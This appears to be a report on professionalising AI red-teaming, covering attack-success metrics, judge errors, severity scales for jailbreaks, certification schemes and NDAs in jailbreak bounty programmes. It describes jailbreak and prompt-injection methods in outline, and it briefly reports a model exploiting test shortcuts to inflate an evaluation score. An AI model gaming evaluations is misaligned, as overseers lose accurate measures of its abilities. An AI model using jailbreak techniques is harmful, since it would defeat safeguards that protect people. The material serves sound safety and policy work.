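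A formula can convert one team's success rate into another's only if every goal is equally hard. If attempts at one goal in fifty always succeed and attempts at the other 49 always fail, the rate is 2% whether a team makes one attempt per goal or 100. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, so a team that wants others to be able to reuse its results has to log every attempt as well as the final percentage.

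Teams also need to agree on what counts as a success. Most now have a program, often another language model, judge the replies. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge correctly recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes, the expected measured rate is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. Something similar has happened in practice. Two automated judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful compliance. Teams should therefore check the judge separately on each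 system they compare.

The requests used in red-teaming may be poor tests. One widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The Microsoft researchers found that only one of its ten prompts about political activities would clearly make a model violate OpenAI's policy by complying. A high attack success rate on such prompts may just mean the model is answering reasonable questions.

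Testers can also use different denominators when they calculate an attack success rate. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, the tool leaves out requests that end in errors. If 100 attacks produce eight successes and 20 errors, this rule gives a success rate of 10% instead of 8%.

The brief that organisers give to testers also affects the results, though less obviously. In a 2026 experiment, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An attacking model then produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions to use against five target models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Medium-length instructions led to a lower success rate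 than short or long ones. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model did (1.31).

The finding about kinds of harm is better supported than the one about examples, because the researchers themselves varied the harms. Whether a brief contained examples depended on which of the five exercises it came from, and those exercises differed in other ways. The researchers also relied on a single judge. Still, two teams clearly could get different results from the same model because their organisers wrote different briefs. If a brief is confidential, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing it on 13 dimensions, such as its length, its definitions of harm and the time allowed. A red-teamer under an NDA might get permission to publish that description more easily than the brief itself.

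Testers could report the attacker's cost instead of the success rate. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If the attack that succeeds 2% of the time costs $1 per attempt, a success costs $50 on average, however many attempts the testers make. Cost is also easier to relate to a threat model, since $50 would deter almost nobody and $5 million would deter most criminals. But teams would still need the same goals and equally reliable judges, and would have to agree on how to price an expert's time.

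Raw counts of harmful outputs are worse than either measure, because ranking companies by them would reward those that looked least carefully. The Tech Coalition, an industry group concerned with child safety online, points out that a higher count may mean only that a company has expanded its testing or become better at detecting harm.

### What reports should state

Several organisations have drawn up reporting rules that would prevent many of these mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) bases the choice of test on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. To compare two systems, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. They should also use the same harness, meaning the tools, memory and other software that surround a model, or a fixed set of harnesses. To find out what one system can do, they should give it the best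 setup a capable user would have. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack the adversary in the threat model could mount.

A fixed harness allows a fair comparison between two systems, but may make them look safer than they are. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget in its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. In AISI's safeguard tests of GPT-5.5, expert red-teamers built a harness that applied the same jailbreak across many turns and malicious requests. A standard set of single prompts would probably have missed how serious that attack was.

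OpenAI also wants evaluators to check whether the results themselves are misleading. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers discounted cases where the model exploited a shortcut in the test. A report should therefore state the claim, the content of the test, the exact system, the budget, how the evaluators drew out the behaviour, and how they checked that the results were valid.

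OpenAI has an interest in how others evaluate its models, and its list applies only "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The list is still demanding, and an evaluator could cite it when asking a developer for permission to publish more. The Canadian guidance fills one gap by recommending that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. It also recommends a confidence interval for nearly every score. A model that passes 83 of 100 tasks has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that passes 87 may be no better.

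Neither list gives much attention to repairs, the last of the four items that practitioners told Ji and Shea-Blymyer they wanted, probably because evaluators write mainly for people who must decide whether to trust or release a system. Red-teamers also write for the engineers who must fix it. A format for red-teamers could adopt most of the evaluators' headings but would need to add one for repairs.

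Getting people to use a format may be harder than designing it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and turns their recommendations into a common record for results. A score such as "99.4% on MATH" is ambiguous because MATH, a mathematics test, has several versions and subsets. An evaluation card records the exact version, subset and scoring rule behind the score. The researchers built software to fill in the cards from public sources because people had seldom adopted earlier forms that they had to complete by hand.

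When the researchers applied the cards to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests, only one party had reported results, so there were no others to check them against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Most of the published results came from ordinary benchmarks, which should be easier to document than a red-team exercise.

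An association could do more than publish a template, because it could refuse any case study or conference talk that lacked the agreed details. Reuel and colleagues deliberately let evaluators leave fields blank, and red-teamers would need a similar rule. They could give a reason for each blank, such as an NDA or the risk of misuse, so readers would know whether the team had forgotten something or was withholding it.

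### Scales for severity

A good report may still leave people arguing about how bad a flaw is. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. The company and the government had no agreed way to discuss whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify this.

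When Anthropic restored access, it published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
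- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

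Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero because every scanner already detects it. A severity score therefore needs a date, and an old score may be a poor guide to present danger.

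A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but gets the maximum score once it is public. That makes sense for measuring immediate risk, but it would be awkward for a professional body, because publishing a case study could raise the flaw's severity score. Researchers who want to compare flaws, rather than decide how urgently to respond, would do better to publish the four scores separately.

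Rival scales measure different things. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN has a Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, which produces a score from 0 to 10. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) says the score draws on how much prohibited content a model produces on subjects such as illegal drugs, chemical weapons and copyrighted text. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* adds that a jailbreak is more severe if it works on models from many companies. On this last criterion, a technique that extracted song lyrics from ten companies' chatbots could rank above one that made a single exceptionally capable model find new software flaws. Anthropic's scale could reverse that order.

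In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own scale, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Support from an industry body may help one approach prevail, but a common scale would not end arguments over severity. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reports that developers contest the severity of findings even when they come from FAR.AI, the established tester he leads. With a shared scale, developers and testers could at least see whether they disagreed about capability gain, scope or something else.

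### Would everyone miss the same flaws?

A common method might make red-teamers too alike. If they all learned the same categories and ran the same tests, they could all overlook the same problem, and their agreement would give everyone false confidence. Real attackers could still find the problem by using other methods.

There is some evidence for this worry. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left more complex risks untested. In the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when they named the poison ricin, a heavily guarded subject. If every team had used the narrower instructions, they would all have thought the model safer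 than it was.

Shared collections of test prompts carry a similar risk. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, which draws on 22 interviews with people who build or use such collections, argues that the choice of prompts and categories determines what counts as harm. Most collections are in English, and the great majority come from institutions in richer countries. Testers who rely on them may miss harms that arise in other languages or build up over a long conversation. Developers can also train their models on published prompts, and good results on those prompts then no longer show how the models would handle new ones.

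The usual reply is that teams can standardise procedure and scoring while keeping their attacks varied. Two teams can each make ten attempts per goal, use the same judge and report under the same headings, even if one team consists of hackers and the other of nurses. The ricin result supports both this reply and the objection. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm but not for physical harm, so no single level of detail suits every subject. A common procedure could require each team to use both broad and narrow briefs, which would make testing more varied than when organisers choose one out of habit.

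The reply is less convincing about scoring. People who compete for prizes or rankings will look for whatever earns points, so if each model response is scored separately, few testers will spend an afternoon on a conversation that becomes dangerous only after twenty turns. Fixed definitions also give power to whoever writes them. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, raises the questions of whose interests red-teaming protects and what counts as problematic behaviour. Whoever wrote a shared scoring sheet would answer both questions for everyone who used it.

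None of these studies gave several teams a common method and then counted the flaws they all missed, so the size of the danger is unknown. An association could run that experiment by having some teams follow its method and others work freely on the same model. In the meantime, it could reserve part of every exercise for unscored open exploration. *Comparison requires valid measurement* is strict about numbers, but it accepts that a single example of unexpected behaviour can be valuable even if nobody measures how often it occurs.

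## Training, certification and accreditation

A shared method helps only if people can carry it out. Employers and clients also need a way to tell who can, which certification provides for individuals and accreditation for organisations. Penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission, have had both for about twenty years. In 2026 several bodies began to offer or develop equivalents for AI red-teaming.

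### What a red-teamer would have to learn

Testing the invoice-paying agent requires several skills besides writing trick prompts. The tester has to imagine how a thief might plausibly act, understand why a language model may treat text in a document as an instruction, and know the surrounding software well enough to trace a payment through it. She needs enough statistics to report a success rate honestly. She also has to keep the agent contained, write a report that an engineer can act on, and know what to do if a manager tells her to stop. Testing for psychological harm would require less knowledge of software and more of psychology.

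The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports research with the Alan Turing Institute on the skills needed in AI auditing, an occupation close to red-teaming. The research found that auditors must be able to judge an AI system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Audit firms relied on training their own staff because relevant courses were expensive and few had much practical use. Large firms can provide this training, but freelance red-teamers have no employer to train them.

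Part of the skill is tacit, learned by practice and hard to write down. Bozdemir, in *DEF CON 33*, describes a 2025 talk about a contest between human testers and AI agents on a large university network. The agents found their first way in after 18 minutes, and the humans took 45. But one human tester put a script where a user profile expected a web address, on a hunch that the site's filter would let it through. An agent missed the flaw even when the researchers prompted it to look. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the contest is weak evidence of what they would miss today. But the tester's hunch came from earlier jobs, which shows why trainees need to see many systems.

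### Four ways to test competence

A knowledge exam is the cheapest test, and thousands of people can sit it at once, but a candidate may be able to define indirect prompt injection without ever having made it work. A well-known example in penetration testing is the Certified Ethical Hacker, an American certificate with a multiple-choice exam. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, a 2016 study of the British industry by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, placed it at the lower end of the entry level, although job advertisements often mentioned it. The study's interviewees thought more of the Offensive Security Certified Professional, which has a demanding exam in a virtual laboratory.

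A practical exam for AI red-teamers could give each candidate a copy of the invoice agent, a limited number of attempts and a day to write a report. Chance would matter more than in an ordinary hacking exam, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. An attack that works on 20% of attempts will fail all ten times in about 11% of ten-attempt exams, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. With 30 attempts, the risk falls to about 0.1%. Examiners would therefore have to allow plenty of attempts or give marks for the reasoning behind a failed attack.

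Exam designers would have to decide whether candidates may use AI. According to Bozdemir, Claude finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, one of the easier hacking competitions, in 2025. A similar exam today might measure the AI's skill more than the candidate's. Banning AI would be unrealistic because many professionals use it at work, but an examiner could interview candidates afterwards and ask them to explain their choices.

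Supervised work tests qualities that a one-day exam cannot, such as patience and tact with a client. CREST, the main British certification body for penetration testers, estimated that its lowest certificate called for 2,500 hours of experience, the next 6,000 and the third 10,000. An AI red-teaming certificate could not yet require 10,000 hours, because someone who had tested language models full time since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, at about 1,700 hours a year, would have fewer than 7,000.

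Continuing education requirements are meant to ensure that skills stay current. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK Scheme Standard* requires companies in CHECK, the government's penetration-testing scheme, to be "regularly performing" such tests to remain members. For AI red-teamers, a short practical exam every year on a new target would probably be more useful than a required number of webinar hours.

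### How penetration testing did it

CREST began in 2006, when there was a "clear need for more regulated professional services", according to Counter Terror Business' *CREST*. It examines individuals, accredits companies and acts as the industry's trade association. To be accredited, a company must satisfy CREST about its information security, operating procedures, testing methodology, and staff vetting and training. It also needs a complaints procedure that lets unhappy clients take disputes to CREST.

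Government and finance gradually built CREST, a voluntary scheme, into their requirements for some of the industry's most valuable work. Public bodies needed a CHECK test to join the government's shared network, and CHECK testers needed security clearance and an industry qualification from CREST or one of two other bodies. For financial firms, the CBEST scheme set requirements for red-team exercises based on intelligence about real attackers, and used CREST's framework and specialist exams. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024), which financial regulators wrote with CREST, directs firms to a list of accredited providers.

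The evidence that these schemes raised quality is encouraging but thin. Knowles and colleagues interviewed 54 people who sold, bought or oversaw security tests. Most thought the schemes had made British testing companies more professional, and companies often said they had adopted formal systems for managing security and quality to gain approval. However, 18 of the 32 interviewees on the selling side worked for CREST members and had a reason to speak well of it. Buyers were less satisfied. Some couldn't tell providers apart even when the providers had CHECK or CREST approval, and one said "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". The researchers found no empirical review of how effective penetration testing was in practice, so they couldn't tell whether certified testers found more flaws.

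Several clients said that other public bodies, for which CHECK tests were compulsory, were deliberately narrowing the scope of those tests because the scheme penalised them for whatever the testers found. These accounts are second-hand, although two testing companies had heard the same. AI developers who face compulsory audits will have a similar incentive.

A certification scheme for AI red-teamers could collect better evidence from the start. Its organisers could plant flaws in a test system, give copies to certified and uncertified red-teamers, and count how many each group finds. If the groups did equally well, buyers would know that the certificate was not worth paying extra for.

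### CREST's two AI accreditations

In July 2026 CREST launched its first accreditation for AI-enabled services. It covers testing *with* AI, as Simpson (2026) explained on CREST's website, though a buyer could easily take it to mean that accredited companies know how to test AI. One set of requirements concerns how a company governs its own use of AI, and another how it uses AI in penetration tests. Companies must show that they supervise their AI tools responsibly, but they need not show that they can jailbreak a model. CREST's research had found that 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI, and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about it. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ten companies had gained the accreditation by early September.

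Testing *of* AI has a separate accreditation, which CREST opened in August. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that assessors look at a company's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and staff competence, and at the evidence behind its conclusions. The standard treats the model as part of a larger system that includes its instructions, memory, data sources and tools, and any other software that its output affects. A tester who followed it would examine the payment system in the invoice example as well as the agent's replies.

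This second accreditation is the closest thing yet to formal recognition for AI red-teaming companies, but it suits only some of them. Applicants must already hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together. That makes sense for a cybersecurity company moving into AI, but a small group of specialists in persuasion or biological weapons would have to qualify in penetration testing, which it doesn't do. The scheme is for companies that sell testing, so a developer's in-house red team isn't eligible. It also covers security alone, which leaves out much of what red-teamers look for, such as bad advice to a distressed user.

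Singapore has planned a broader scheme to accredit companies that test AI systems. A minister announced it in May 2026, partly because businesses had no clear definition of a qualified tester, according to Singapore EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* gives the third quarter of 2026 as the expected opening date. Assessors would check each service a company claims to offer against published guidelines, including those on safety and reliability. The foundation warns buyers that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe and does not cover changes made after the test.

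### Certificates for individuals

ISC2, the non-profit behind the widely held cybersecurity certificate CISSP, is preparing a certificate for AI security. Its other exams already included questions about AI, but practitioners persuaded it that the subject had become too large for them, Dubie (2026) reported in July in *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*. About 10,000 volunteers then helped define the job through surveys. In October, ISC2 published an outline and sought 3,000 people to take a pilot exam in December 2026. If the pilot goes well, the certificate will be available in early 2027, according to Poireault (2026) in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*.

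The exam has six domains: basic concepts, governance, data and model security, secure design, operations, and a last one that combines threats, testing and management of the AI lifecycle. Testing is therefore only part of one domain. The certificate is mainly for people who protect AI systems, so an employer hiring a red-teamer would need other evidence of a candidate's ability.

Hack The Box, a company that teaches hacking through practical exercises, offers training that is closer to the job. Its AI Red Teamer path, built with Google, is meant to pass on the experience of Google's own red team to people entering the field. Developers rarely share in-house knowledge with outsiders in an organised form, so the path gives some support to the idea that red-teamers can share what they know. However, a course from one developer will reflect that developer's approach. ISTQB, an international body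 for software testers, offers a more general certificate. Like CREST's programme, it covers both testing of AI and testing with AI, according to BCS's *ISTQB® Certified Tester Foundation Level*, but it is suitable even for managers who want only a basic understanding.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The British government wants to go further and establish a profession of AI assurance, which covers all the ways of checking that an AI system is trustworthy. Its 2025 roadmap compared three routes: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that assurance companies use, and accrediting the companies themselves. The government preferred the first because it thought the market too young for the other two. Certifying processes can also be slow. Companies typically waited six months to a year for certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme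 for secure IT products.

Even for individuals, the government chose to start with groundwork because it thought setting up a regulator immediately might be premature. Certificates in AI assurance already existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, had not accredited any of the issuers. In June 2026 the government convened a consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing, for an initial year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out the consortium's tasks for that year, which include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a process for registering practitioners. The founding members include UKAS, the national standards body and the national measurement laboratory, but no organisation that specialises in red-teaming.

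At the end of November 2026 the consortium was still working on these. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, Buckley (2026) described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" and called on the government to support flexible routes to certification. Buckley works for techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so this is an insider's view. Red-teamers who want adversarial testing to have its own place in the skills framework have until about the middle of 2027 to argue for it. The roadmap suggests starting any certification with auditors.

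### Objections to certificates

The National Research Council's worry that standards go out of date also applies to syllabuses. Most of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed opposed any new standard for individual penetration testers, partly for this reason, and AI changes even faster. ISC2 needs at least half a year to go from a call for volunteers to a working exam, long enough for a jailbreak to appear, spread and stop working. This delay is a good reason not to examine people on particular jailbreaks. It matters much less for threat modelling, statistics and report writing, and examiners can replace the target system every year without rewriting the syllabus. Singapore's accreditation would lapse after 12 months for a similar reason.

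Certificates also reward the skills that examiners can mark. Candidates in a laboratory exam know that somebody has planted a flaw, but in real work there may be no flaw they can find, and they have to decide when to stop looking and how confident to be. A tester who asks whether the company should let an agent pay invoices at all may prevent more harm than one who breaks the agent, but would earn no marks for asking. Supervised work can reveal this kind of judgement, which is a reason not to rely on exams alone.

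Entry rules can exclude skilled testers. ISC2 will require four years of paid, full-time experience in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity. The lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original Arena and most of the testers in the Chinese study would probably not qualify. CISSP holders can skip the experience requirement, so a network security manager who has never attacked a model could qualify before someone who has spent three years mostly attacking models. Fees also exclude people, although AI Verify Foundation plans to charge none. A practical exam open to anyone would be fairer, with experience recorded separately for employers who care about it.

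The last complaint is that certifiers profit from demand they help to create and answer to nobody. CREST describes its model as self-regulation and hopes that its charter on responsible AI use will make "regulation less necessary" (Poireault, 2026, *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*). A case from 2020 shows why self-regulation is difficult. Someone posted files online from NCC Group, a CREST member, including material about CREST's exams. A CREST official who was also a director of NCC Group stood aside from the inquiry, and CREST hired an investigator from outside the industry. He found that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and their exam NDAs between 2012 and 2014, but found no sign that anyone had gained an advantage.

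CREST imposed new requirements on the company but did not expel it. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that critics wanted more accountability for certifiers as well as for the people they certify. Having an outside body accredit the certifier would partly meet this demand. The affair also showed that the value of a fixed exam depends on candidates keeping its contents secret. An exam with a new target each time would need less secrecy, and teachers could use the old targets in class.

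### Training people who cannot show their work

NDAs make it hard for red-teamers to prove their experience. CHECK asked companies for examples of previous reports, and Singapore's scheme looks for a relevant track record. A red-teamer who has spent three years testing unreleased models may be unable to name any of them or show what she found, so a newcomer with a few good results in public contests may have a more impressive portfolio.

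Red-teamers bound by an NDA could still prove part of their experience. A developer could confirm in writing how many hours someone worked and what kinds of system she tested, without describing the findings. An assessor could also sign the same NDA and read her reports on the developer's premises. Both options depend on the goodwill of a company that may have no interest in helping a contractor find other work. The simplest solution is a practical exam, because a candidate who can break an unfamiliar system in front of an examiner doesn't need to prove her past work.

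Red-teaming is hard to teach from real cases because an entire case may be confidential, whereas medical students can study real cases with the names removed. A company's instructors can use its past failures to train colleagues, but outside teachers have to rely on published attacks, many of which no longer work. People trained outside the large developers therefore learn less about how flaws are found and fixed.

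Synthetic targets, which are systems built for practice, can fill much of this gap. A teacher could create a fictional company with made-up suppliers and invoices, and run its payment agent on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Students could attack it freely and publish everything they found. The teacher would know where the flaws were and could see what each student missed. Such an exercise can teach attack techniques, scoring, containment and report writing. It prepares students less well for surprises, because the teacher can plant only the kinds of flaw she already knows. It also does not reproduce the pressure from managers that the testers in China described, although a role-play with an impatient client might help.

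Retired models would let students study flaws that nobody planted. After withdrawing a model, a developer could release the red team's reports and keep a copy running for students, who could try to find the same problems and then compare their work with the reports. Some cases would still be unsafe to share, because later models may have the same weakness and instructions for making a poison remain dangerous however old the model is. Old models are also easier to break than new ones, so they would be more useful for teaching how a team investigated a flaw than for practising current attacks.

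Trainees can get some experience only by working on unreleased models with the latest safeguards, which requires signing an NDA. An association could ask developers to take trainees from universities and smaller companies, on the same terms as other testers and under an experienced supervisor. The supervisor could then sign off on each trainee's hours and demonstrated skills without naming the model.

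## What non-disclosure agreements forbid and what they leave open

Supervisors who sign off trainees' hours and red-teamers who want to describe their work in a talk have to know what their NDAs let them reveal. These agreements don't necessarily cover everything they did. Two people who ran identical tests may be free to disclose different things because their contracts define the protected information differently.

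### The parts of an NDA

An NDA binds only those who sign it. Bounty participants usually sign as individuals, while a testing company may sign for the whole firm and put matching terms in its employees' contracts. A red-teamer can therefore owe secrecy to a developer she has never dealt with directly. A stranger who overhears her on a train is not bound by the NDA, but trade-secret law may still stop him from using information he knows was leaked.

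What an NDA forbids depends mostly on how it defines confidential information. A common business NDA covers what one company hands to another, such as the design of the invoice-paying agent or its list of suppliers. Under that wording, a red-teamer could argue that her malicious invoice was never confidential, because she wrote it herself. Developers can prevent this argument by extending the definition to whatever the tester produces or learns during the work.

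Ordinary business NDAs often run for two to five years, or for as long as a trade secret stays secret. A jailbreak may stop working within weeks, so even a two-year term can outlast the danger that justified it.

Most NDAs also list exclusions. A tester may usually reveal information that was already public or became public through no fault of hers, that she knew before the job, that someone else lawfully gave her, or that she discovered independently. She may also disclose information when a court orders it. She keeps her general skills, so a red-teamer who has learned to spot badly protected agents can use that skill for her next client. Some contracts state this in a "residuals" clause, which covers whatever people retain in their unaided memory. But exclusions can be hard to prove, and a tester who says she discovered an attack independently will need dated notes as evidence.

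Almost every NDA lets the company consent to publication. A good consent clause sets a deadline and lists the grounds for refusal. Without these, a company can block publication by not answering the request.

If a tester breaks the contract, the company can sue her for damages or ask a court to order her to stop. Suing over a conference talk would be expensive and embarrassing for the company, so she is more likely to lose a bounty or future invitations. Employees may have more at stake. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested shares unless they signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. A non-disparagement clause goes further than an NDA because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts.

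### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Even without an NDA, a red-teamer may have to keep a flaw secret under an embargo, which lets her publish on an agreed date or once the developer has fixed the flaw. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS, describe the traditional practice in cybersecurity as an embargo of a few months, during which researchers could still privately warn others affected by the flaw.

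A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law protects trade secrets even without an NDA, but an NDA helps the owner show that it took those steps, which gives companies a reason to avoid exceptions in their NDAs. Trade-secret law in the US and the EU generally allows people to discover a secret independently or work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully. Someone who finds a weakness in a public chatbot just by talking to it has probably not stolen a trade secret, even if they broke the company's terms of use.

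Governments protect classified information through criminal law, and a company cannot consent to its release. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts nuclear weapons data, and its restrictions can apply to information that private citizens work out for themselves. Courts have never settled how broadly they apply to such information. A red-teamer who got a model to design part of a nuclear weapon might therefore hold restricted information that no official had given her.

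Finally, a tester may choose to withhold details because they are dangerous, as Feffer and colleagues did with their raw attacks. When a speaker says she can't show the prompt, the reason matters, because colleagues can try to change her mind about a voluntary decision, but only the developer can release her from a contract.

### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice. Unlike an NDA, it can stop a court from demanding documents. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, explains that developers might want this protection because thorough red-teaming leaves a long paper trail. Someone suing the company could use that trail to show that the company knew about a flaw and did too little.

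Eichen and colleagues, who are lawyers, wrote about US federal law while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force and before any court had ruled directly on red-team results. They expected a court to decide whether a test was privileged by asking if its main purpose was legal advice or ordinary business. A company has a good claim to privilege if its lawyers order a test of whether its hiring tool discriminates, but not if it merely involves a lawyer in routine testing. After a data breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for business purposes and a separate one for its outside lawyers, and the court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged. Eichen and colleagues suggest dividing red-teaming the same way, with different teams or even different vendors.

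A court would also ask whether the company had given up its privilege by sharing the results. Disclosing even a summary to the public or a regulator may expose the full findings and related documents. Eichen and colleagues therefore think it safest to disclose nothing, or as little as possible. They also advise companies to show the results only to employees who need them to deal with the legal risks.

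This advice makes sense for a company facing lawsuits, but it is bad for shared practice. A developer's lawyers might refuse permission for a talk about a jailbreak that is no longer dangerous because of what the talk could expose in court. They might also keep the findings from engineers working on the company's other products. The red-teamer can't waive the privilege because it belongs to the client.

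Privilege may keep the other side from obtaining the red team's report, but it does not protect the underlying facts. The other side can still ask an employee under oath whether the invoice agent ever paid the wrong account.

### What two bounty programmes forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, on questions about biological threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions from a new chat. Its disclosure rule is one sentence: "All prompts, completions [the model's replies], findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI had used the same sentence for a round that opened in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and again for GPT-5 that August. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme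 and raised the top reward to $50,000. Participants must still sign an NDA, but the announcement does not state its scope.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and has more detailed terms. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not disclose:

- jailbreaks or vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones"
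- the test questions
- details of the safeguards, including the classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content
- information about the models being tested
- the identity of other participants
- any other information related to the programme.

The last item makes everything confidential by default. If a participant wants to mention something not on the list, such as how long Anthropic took to reply, she has to ask. Anthropic may use, share or publish what she submits indefinitely, with no further obligation to her, so it could publish a jailbreak that she is not allowed to publish herself.

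Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose, since the test questions would lose much of their value if attackers could practise on them, and Anthropic has used the bounty to test unreleased classifiers. But neither reason justifies silence about the general nature of a flaw that the company has already fixed in a public model. Both published rules are short summaries, so the contract each participant signs may contain exclusions or extra restrictions that change what that participant can disclose.

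Gleave and Barton-Cooper seem to go too far in Anthropic's case when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak of this kind. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its bounty for ordinary software flaws, but gives an email address for reporting them. Having a form or an address does not settle what the reporter may publish afterwards.

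According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 lets anyone submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA and publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing, whereas a red-teamer could earn $35,000 for a biology jailbreak but lose the right to discuss it.

### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

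Developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, so the models can share weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to create strings of characters that defeated safeguards, then found that some also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. When an ordinary software flaw affects several companies, it is usually because they use the same code. With a jailbreak, people may have to test other models to find out which are vulnerable.

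Suppose a participant in Anthropic's bounty finds a universal jailbreak and suspects that it also works on an OpenAI model. Testing it could count as disclosure, depending on the contract, because typing the jailbreak into ChatGPT gives OpenAI a copy. If the attack works, she has a good reason to warn OpenAI, but Anthropic's terms forbid her to disclose the jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe such warnings as legally ambiguous under both companies' NDAs.

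Joining both bounties would not solve the problem. Submitting the jailbreak to OpenAI might break her agreement with Anthropic, and once OpenAI's NDA also covered it, she might need both companies' consent to warn Google. Her position would be stronger if the contracts exempted prior knowledge from confidentiality and she had dated proof that she knew the attack before joining either programme. But neither company's published terms mention such an exemption.

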